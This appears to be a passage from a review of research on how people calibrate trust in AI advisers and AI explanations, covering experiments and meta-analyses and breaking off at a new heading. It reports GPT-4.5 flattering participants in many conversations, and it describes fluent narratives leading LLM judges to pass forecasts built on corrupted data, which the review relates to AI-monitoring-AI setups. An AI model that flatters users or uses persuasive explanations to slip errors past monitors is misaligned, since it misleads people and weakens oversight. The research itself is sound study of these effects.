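People can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the correct answers. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging advisers this way is reasonable for people whose own opinions are usually right.

In the new experiments, participants could not tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one by comparing its answers with their own opinions. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. Both assistants therefore agreed with the participant on two of the four questions.

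The results therefore apply most to people asking about subjects on which their own beliefs are no better than chance. An experienced nurse asking about nursing would probably notice four wrong answers in a row. But people often ask a language model because they don't know the answer, and with many decisions, such as which job to take, they never find out whether the advice was right.

Participants were somewhat able to resist wrong answers. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, an assistant that disagreed with participants persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. However, people who had rejected the unhelpful assistant's earlier answers were no more sceptical of it at the end. They seem to have rejected individual answers without counting them against the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough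 to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

This resistance depended on how confident people were in their initial answer. Jones and colleagues pooled cases from all four experiments, using only those in which an assistant's record could not distort the comparison. They estimated that right answers had almost no advantage over wrong ones among people who were 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident. This advantage did not appear when the assistant stated an answer without discussing it, so something in the conversation must have helped people detect errors.

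### High starting trust and the comparison with people

Trust in the assistant started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. By the final question, this rate was 90% for the helpful assistant, an increase that could be due to chance, and 55% for the mixed assistant.

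The researchers conclude that experience with language models lowers people's trust more than it raises it. This fits people who start out optimistic, since their trust has little room to rise. But in the third experiment, people who saw the helpful assistant proved right followed it far more than those who had no feedback (67% and 38%), although this comparison was not one of the planned tests. A good record may have little effect when people are already inclined to agree with an assistant, and more when it contradicts something they feel sure of.

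The fourth experiment also had human advisers, whom the researchers recruited online and told which answer to defend. Overall, participants ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A perfect record helped the model, as the table shows, but made no significant difference for humans. People switched to a helpful human's answer 51% of the time and a mixed one's 45%.

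The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human. Most people who talked to the language model recognised it as an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI too. The study therefore compares what the model and people wrote more than it compares attitudes towards them. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Even when defending a right answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. A participant might have learned that a human adviser was right and still have remembered the bad argument.

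Together with Dietvorst's experiments, these results suggest that people rely more on past performance when predicting how a machine will do than when predicting how a person will do. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after seeing it make errors, but usually didn't lose confidence in a human who made errors. In the fourth experiment, past performance affected whether people followed a model but not whether they followed a human. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be because people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans.

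It's unclear how far these findings apply to months of ordinary use. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one US university. The fourth experiment used American adults, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and each person had only five short conversations. The assistants also argued for whichever answer they had been assigned, whereas an ordinary assistant usually gives the answer it calculates to be most likely.

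### Fifteen skin lesions and five introductions

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) examined whether people learn over a slightly longer series of cases, with an AI that was not set up to persuade them. The 418 UK participants, who were not selected for medical knowledge, saw 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with the AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how closely the case resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. Those with the most accurate estimates could win a £1.50 bonus.

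Before they started, participants saw one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was not confident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output, although the lesion was the same.

The introductions had little effect. Examples of confident predictions and examples of unconfident ones led to similar trust. Only the demonstration of the AI's limits made a fairly consistent difference to how well people's trust matched the AI's accuracy, and even this depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. They compared people's ratings with six benchmarks, such as the share of correct predictions among the cases each person saw. People who saw the limits differed significantly from those who saw no examples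 on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how inclined people already were to trust AI.

Participants saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was performing. But a large part of that 31% may be built into the measure. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, they would be 10 points off with a set on which the AI was 80% accurate, and 30 points off with a set on which it was 40% accurate. The set would then explain much of the variation in calibration even though nobody had learned anything. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the set explained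 only about 6% of the variation.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. A lack of improvement would be unsurprising, since participants never learned which lesions were melanomas and could judge the AI only by what was on the screen. Participants' average trust changed little during the task. However, the statistical models that would have tested for improvement case by case did not give reliable results, so the study can't exclude some gradual improvement in calibration.

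### First impressions and drifting estimates

If first impressions matter, two people who see an AI system's same successes and failures in a different order may trust it to different degrees. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier controlled studies in which early cues shaped how people later understood a system and relied on it. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give two groups the same answers, with the mistakes first for one group and last for the other. Jones and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in their experiments, so their results can't show whether the order mattered.

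People can also think that a system's accuracy is changing when it isn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants thought that it became less accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed constant. In similar experiments with a system that sorted texts by topic, accuracy was also constant, but participants thought that it improved.

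Some of this may be ordinary learning. In the count, an optimist's estimate of a system's accuracy falls from 80% to 53% while the actual accuracy stays at 50%, and the optimist might mistake this for a decline in the system. But the count doesn't explain the effect of correcting the system's mistakes. In the photograph task, participants who moved the boxes to where they should have been thought the system was less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked each result as right or wrong. Whether they believed that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference.

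People may remember an error better when they have to repair it than when they only notice it. Correcting the system lowered trust in the photograph task but not in the text task, where participants adjusted the list of words most relevant to the topic. Honeycutt and colleagues had predicted this difference because a box is either around the object or not, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. People may therefore have felt that they were adapting the text system to their own way of thinking. This might also explain why people in Dietvorst's later experiments were willing to use an algorithm that they could modify, despite the result of the photograph task.

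### Experience with yesterday's model

Counting successes and failures is a good way to judge a system's accuracy only if the system stays the same, but AI developers now release new models every few weeks. Suppose someone has checked 100 answers from a model and found 90 of them right. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right only 60% of the time on this person's questions. After 20 answers from the new model, 12 of them right, the person's count is 102 out of 120, or 85%. The more experience they had with the old model, the longer they will take to notice the change. They could start over with each new model, but 20 answers give only a rough estimate of its accuracy, and the developer may replace the model before they can check enough answers to get a better estimate.

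A new model can also make different kinds of mistakes, or argue for them differently. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a wrong answer it was supposed to defend, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. People who had learned to distrust the assistant when it flattered them, or to test it by pushing back, would have found these habits much less useful with GPT-5. Part of the change may be due to the participants, who were students in the first three experiments but not in the fourth.

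Experience with one model may also be a poor guide to another that is available at the same time, if the two differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. For example, two models might each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One guesses wrongly on 3 of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest, so 3 of its 73 answers are wrong. The other guesses wrongly on 18 and declines the rest, so 18 of its 88 answers are wrong. A user of the cautious model would learn that its answers are almost always right. If this user switched to the other model and trusted it as much, about one in five of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

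A bad experience with one AI system can also make people distrust later ones. In one of the studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, staff at community health centres in Ontario named earlier negative experiences among the things that affected their trust in AI. A nurse who gave up on a poor transcription tool may never try its replacement, and so never find out whether it is better.

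## Why can an explanation make people surer without making them more accurate?

People who never find out whether an AI system was right have to judge its answers by how convincing they are, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this, mostly based on experiments that didn't involve AI. Some of these reasons have been better supported than others when researchers tested them on AI explanations.

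### Explaining a claim makes it easier to believe

In an experiment that Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe, imagining Gerald Ford winning a presidential election made people think a Ford victory was more likely. Explaining has a similar effect. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, cite experiments by Anderson and colleagues in which people explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters. They then believed in the link more strongly than they had before, and more strongly than people who hadn't explained it.

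Koehler (1991) reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed a cause. To explain a claim, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for. When they stop assuming the claim, they still find it more likely than before, and they find alternatives that they never tried out in the same way less likely.

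An AI system that calls a skin mark a melanoma because of its irregular border leads the reader to consider how the mark could be a melanoma. If Koehler is right, this should make the reader more confident in the answer even if it is wrong, as long as the reason is plausible. The reader's confidence should rise less if they also consider how the mark could be a mole.

In most of the studies behind this idea, people produced the explanation themselves. AI users usually read one instead, but reading seems to be enough to raise confidence. Tešić and Hahn gave 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. About half of them also read a few sentences on how this would have worked, with the healthy staying at home and the rich fleeing to the country. Average confidence was 59% without these sentences and 70% with them, and it was higher for all five claims.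 Reading an explanation therefore does strengthen belief, but it's less clear that Koehler's mechanism is the cause when people read an AI's reasons. Experiments that only add or remove an explanation can't settle this, because nearly every other mechanism predicts the same rise.

### Overrating one's own understanding

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people think they understand how things work until they have to explain them, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point rating scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings of their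 own understanding fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People who receive explanations tend to overestimate how much they understand. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who understand what they can observe about something wrongly assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it. Chromik and co-authors extended this result to AI explanations in 2021, finding that users' sense of understanding a model fell when the researchers examined their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may strengthen the illusion, because people may feel that they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. This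 is plausible but still a conjecture.

The illusion is about how well readers understand an explanation, so it doesn't by itself make them surer that an AI's answer is right. People can overrate their grasp of an argument and still reject it. The illusion affects trust only if readers take the feeling of understanding as a sign that the explanation is true.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that people, including scientists, accept an explanation and stop looking when it "feels right". Trout attributes this feeling largely to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem predictable once people know it. The evidence includes episodes from the history of science. Galen explained melancholy by an excess of black bile, and Ptolemy thought that the regular lengthening and shortening of the days required the earth to be at the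 centre of the universe. Both presumably had much the same feeling as Darwin, who called the explanation of species by natural selection "so satisfactory".

These cases show that a feeling of understanding can accompany a false theory, but not how often it does, since Trout chose them to make the point. By the odds formula given earlier, the feeling is useless as evidence only if false explanations produce it as often as true ones do. Trout's claim that the feeling doesn't track accuracy is nearly the same, but a handful of episodes can't establish it.

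The claim that people stop looking is easier to test on AI users. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people given written explanations were much less likely to open every source document, as Trout would expect. But they may have skipped some because they felt they understood, or because the explanation looked like a summary that would save them the reading.

### Explanations without content

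An explanation might also raise trust simply by being there. The usual evidence is a copying machine experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use the copier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person they asked.

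| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours and made no difference for large ones. Popular accounts tend to leave out the result for large favours. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) objects to this and adds that even the evidence for small favours is weak. The rise from 60% to 93% means that 14 people agreed instead of 9, and its standard error is 14 percentage points. The evidence that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is weaker still, because the difference between the two effects is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

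Folkes repeated the experiment with different reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the person asking said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is a much weaker claim than what most people take from the original study, that any reason is as good as a real one.

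Even if the original result is right, it's about letting a stranger go first, which people can do without believing anything the stranger says. Following an AI's advice on a loan or a diagnosis is also more like doing the large favour, because people can lose a lot by it.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw supposedly empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw fuller ones, which mentioned calories and body mass index and gave the system's certainty.

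Only two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw fuller ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group, so they only described their results. A gap as large as none versus four out of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been acting on the promise.

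Other experiments suggest that an explanation's content matters. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Papenmeier and colleagues found that random highlights lowered trust in their tweet classifier. An explanation that looks foolish can therefore reduce trust in a system, so it is probably wrong to think that any explanation will increase it. There is better support for the idea that any plausible explanation will increase trust, but an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues counts against it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, they had people judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. The researchers expected plausible but unfaithful explanations to win unwarranted trust in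 the AI, but fewer people followed it with these explanations than with none.

### Length, wording and the model's own certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a language model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability that users don't normally see. For short-answer trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

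In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and its ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into groups according to the confidence that people, or the model, had in them:

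calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × gap between the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right)

The researchers measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

| AUC | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
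|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d', an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d' of about 0.32, and an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d' of about 0.95. The models therefore had useful information about which of their answers were right, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

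People also thought that the models were more accurate than they were. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. On easier questions, the same high confidence in the models would have been more accurate.

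The second experiment varied the explanations shown to another 179 people. The answers began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 or 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words.

People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably in part because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

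The longer versions also contained more reasons, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study by Goldberg and colleagues that comes closer to separating the two. It found that people consider longer peer reviews more persuasive even if the extra length adds no information.

To estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's certainty, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases from the second experiment in which the two happened to match. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen ordinary explanations. The participants had seen wording that was often misleading, so people who used a system that always reported its certainty might learn to give the wording more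 weight. Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the explanations sounded so confident. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The other is that a model that has already given its answer may go on to produce whatever text best fits that answer. If so, the model's text is one-sided in the way Koehler described in people who assume a claim is true in order to explain it.

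These models are now several generations old. Current models would answer far more of the questions correctly, which would probably shrink the overestimate on this set, but wouldn't necessarily help readers spot the remaining errors. When Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argue for wrong answers, many people switched from right answers to wrong ones.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in step-by-step reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning so that it contradicted itself, invented a detail or left out an important step. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions but only 39% of the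 omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound reasoning.

Confident wording reduced the odds that people would flag an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. This estimate includes cases where the reasoning was sound, so the wording may have made people less inclined to report errors in general. The wording had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the system or agreed with its verdict. Steyvers and colleagues found a strong effect of wording, which may be because few people could judge their professional-level exam questions for themselves, whereas people have their own opinions on moral questions. Park and colleagues used reasoning from GPT-4V, which is now an old model.

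### Narratives that reassured other models

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that fluent written explanations did not make judges more accurate and sometimes made them more confident. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, and the same models had written the explanations. The explanations described in prose the SHAP values for forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use.

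In one experiment, judges estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When they saw only the forecast and its inputs, their average confidence in wrong estimates was 3.46. It rose to 3.90 when they also saw the SHAP values, statistics on the forecasting model's errors and a written narrative. The narrative accounts for little of that rise. Across all estimates, right and wrong, average confidence was 3.33 with the forecast and inputs alone, 3.81 with the SHAP values and statistics added, and 3.92 with the narrative as well. The increase from adding the narrative was not statistically significant. Accuracy in the same three conditions was 36%, 42% and 39%, and these differences weren't significant either.

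Another experiment sometimes paired a forecast with a narrative written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence for this is thin, because the wrong narrative's effect fell just short of statistical significance, and failing to detect a difference between 3.90 and 3.95 doesn't show that content had no effect.

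The effect was clearest for forecasts based on corrupted data. The researchers altered the record of past consumption so that it was too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones, and the judges decided whether each forecast was reliable. They caught 30% of the bad forecasts without a narrative and 15% with one. But narratives also raised the share of good forecasts that the judges called reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad, measured by d' with "reliable" counted as acceptance, hardly changed, from about 1.12 to 1.08, so the narratives mostly made the judges more willing to accept any forecast.

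This is relevant to systems in which one AI model monitors another by reading its explanations. It provides only a hypothesis about human trust. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible than the models were, but they haven't tested this.

### When is it sensible to be reassured?

A good explanation is often evidence of competence. A plumber who can say why the boiler failed is more likely to be right than one who can't. The later experiments by Tešić and Hahn suggest that people reason this way. When a speaker in a written dialogue explained a claim, readers rated the claim as more likely and the speaker as more reliable (58%, compared with 45% without an explanation). The largest experiment, with 959 people, varied the speaker's expertise. An explanation raised confidence in the claim from 49% to 60% when the speaker was a novice, such as a high-school student,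 but only from 65% to 70% when the speaker was an expert. This makes sense if readers treat an explanation partly as a sign of competence, because they need that sign less from a known expert.

The speakers in these dialogues were people. For a person, knowing the answer makes it much easier to produce a good explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation of a wrong answer with little more difficulty than a right one, so readers who judge it as they would judge a person may reason sensibly from a false premise. Several changes to an experiment would help to tell this apart from the other mechanisms:

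| Change to the experiment | If readers are inferring competence | If another mechanism is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Tell readers that a coin toss decided which answer the AI would defend | Confidence rises only if the argument itself is good | Confidence still rises if they merely think through why the answer might be true |
| Substitute an explanation of a different case | Confidence falls when they notice | Confidence stays up if the presence of an explanation is enough |
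| Add words but no information | No change if they know that length is no guide to accuracy | Confidence rises if length itself persuades |
| Have readers spell out the explanation before they rate the answer | Little change, since they are relying on the AI's competence | Confidence falls if it came from overrating their own understanding |

The assistants in Jones and colleagues' study already defended whichever answer the researchers assigned, so the coin toss would take little more than an extra line in the instructions.

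Another test is whether explanations raise readers' average confidence. Suppose readers know that a system is right 80% of the time and that it explains every answer. If they are reasoning well, convincing explanations will raise their confidence and unconvincing ones will lower it, but the average will stay at 80%. In the example with the odds formula, 78% of the explanations were convincing and raised the probability to about 92%, while the other 22% lowered it to about 36%. The weighted average is 80%. If explanations raise the average among readers who know the system's accuracy, something other than sound reasoning is causing the increase. The same increase among readers who don't know the accuracy is harder to interpret, because good explanations may give them a reason to think better of the whole system.

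Readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were wrong to trust longer explanations more, because the researchers had spread the different lengths evenly over the questions, so a long explanation was no more likely to accompany a right answer. But the mistake may have been reasonable for readers who had learned from human writers that people with more to say about a subject usually know more about it.

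## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, estimate how explanations affect trust and accuracy. Neither directly measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, so their results need to be read alongside experiments that analyze right and wrong answers separately.

### Explainability and trust in 90 studies

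*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. People tended to trust a system more when it was more explainable. The correlation was about 0.20, so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The published estimate of that variation suggests that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

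Neither this correlation nor a higher average trust rating can show whether the trust was justified, because neither accounts for how accurate the systems were. A useful explanation can even weaken the correlation by reducing trust, as when LIME exposed a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Causation may also run backwards in questionnaire studies, since people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

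The paper's description of its sample is also puzzling. Atf and Lewis say that they excluded qualitative and mixed-methods studies that reported no statistics, but also that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Perhaps these 30 reported enough numbers to be usable, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how they got a correlation with trust from an interview study. In the abstract they call the correlation of 0.20 moderate, but it is weak by the scale they give in the paper. It is best treated as a rough sign that explanations and trust tend to go together.

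### Explanations and accuracy in 27 articles

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) asked whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate. The meta-analysis covers 27 articles reporting 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose between set options. Haag left out experiments that gave the same people several kinds of support in turn, because what they learn under one can carry over to the next.

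The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations scored 0.52 higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, predictions with explanations raise accuracy by about 5 points compared with no help, and by about 1 point compared with predictions alone.

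Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. Researchers commonly did not say how they had assigned people to groups, or they excluded participants after assigning them. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

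The kind of explanation made no detectable difference. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that highlight or weight the inputs, 0.07 for those that show similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first gain was significantly above zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't justify preferring the first kind.

An average gain near zero may mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Haag measured overall accuracy and so can't tell which of these happened.

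### Gains on right answers, losses on wrong ones

The best-known early evidence for the second possibility comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that in earlier studies that reported explanations improved people's decisions, the AI alone was usually more accurate than the people it was helping, even when they had its explanations. In one such study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 51% alone and 75% with help, but the AI scored 87%, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores.

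Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of logical reasoning. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, reached 88%. In all three tasks, people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

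For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

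Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with explanations written by a language model. Their 308 participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether an explanation came with it, and whether it included links to sources. The last column of the table gives d', calculated from the published averages.

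| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible.

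Explanations increased agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and by about 5 for wrong ones. The difference between these increases is only about 1.3 times its standard error if every response is treated as independent, so it is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The increases themselves are clearer evidence that explanations made people agree more in general.

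The explanations were of so little use because participants found wrong answers as well justified as right ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without explanations or links, participants said they would ask one for about 65% of wrong answers, but with an explanation this fell to 28%.

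Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the answer about Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant that the answer was wrong.

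Links to sources raised people's agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because Kim and colleagues obtained them by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They report that these explanations were similar in nature to what the model wrote when they simply asked the question.

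### Showing reasoning to people who know more than the AI

A user who knows something the AI doesn't should be well placed to catch its mistakes. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning helps or hinders such a user.

The 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted more toward the right answer than either of the other scores. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

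One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three separate arguments.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

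All three groups sensibly followed the AI less once they knew something it didn't. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who didn't. Since people had already committed to an answer of their own, they can't simply have used the AI to avoid thinking about the candidate. More arguments made no detectable difference to agreement, whereas longer explanations made people more confident in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

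Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning leads people to use less of their own knowledge. The agreement rates fit this, but the fall from 18.2 to 15.0 points in how much extra information improved accuracy probably overstates the harm. When participants and the AI had the same information, seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate, because the AI was better at the task and they followed it more. That higher starting accuracy would shrink the improvement even if the reasoning had no effect on accuracy once people had the extra information.

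That small benefit still matters, because someone who knows no more than the AI and is worse at the task does better by agreeing with it more. Agreeing more becomes harmful when the person has relevant information that the AI lacks. The experiment did not show in either case that reading the AI's reasoning helped people identify its mistakes.

The reasoning that participants saw also left out doubts that a raw trace can include. The researchers had a model condense Gemini's reasoning into three arguments that supported its decision, written as if it were thinking aloud. Their instructions for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Yet they had expected reasoning to help users partly because it contains signs of inconsistency and doubt. Commercial chatbots also show condensed reasoning, so the test is realistic in that respect, but the results may not apply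 to traces that include doubts.

### Are reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative"?

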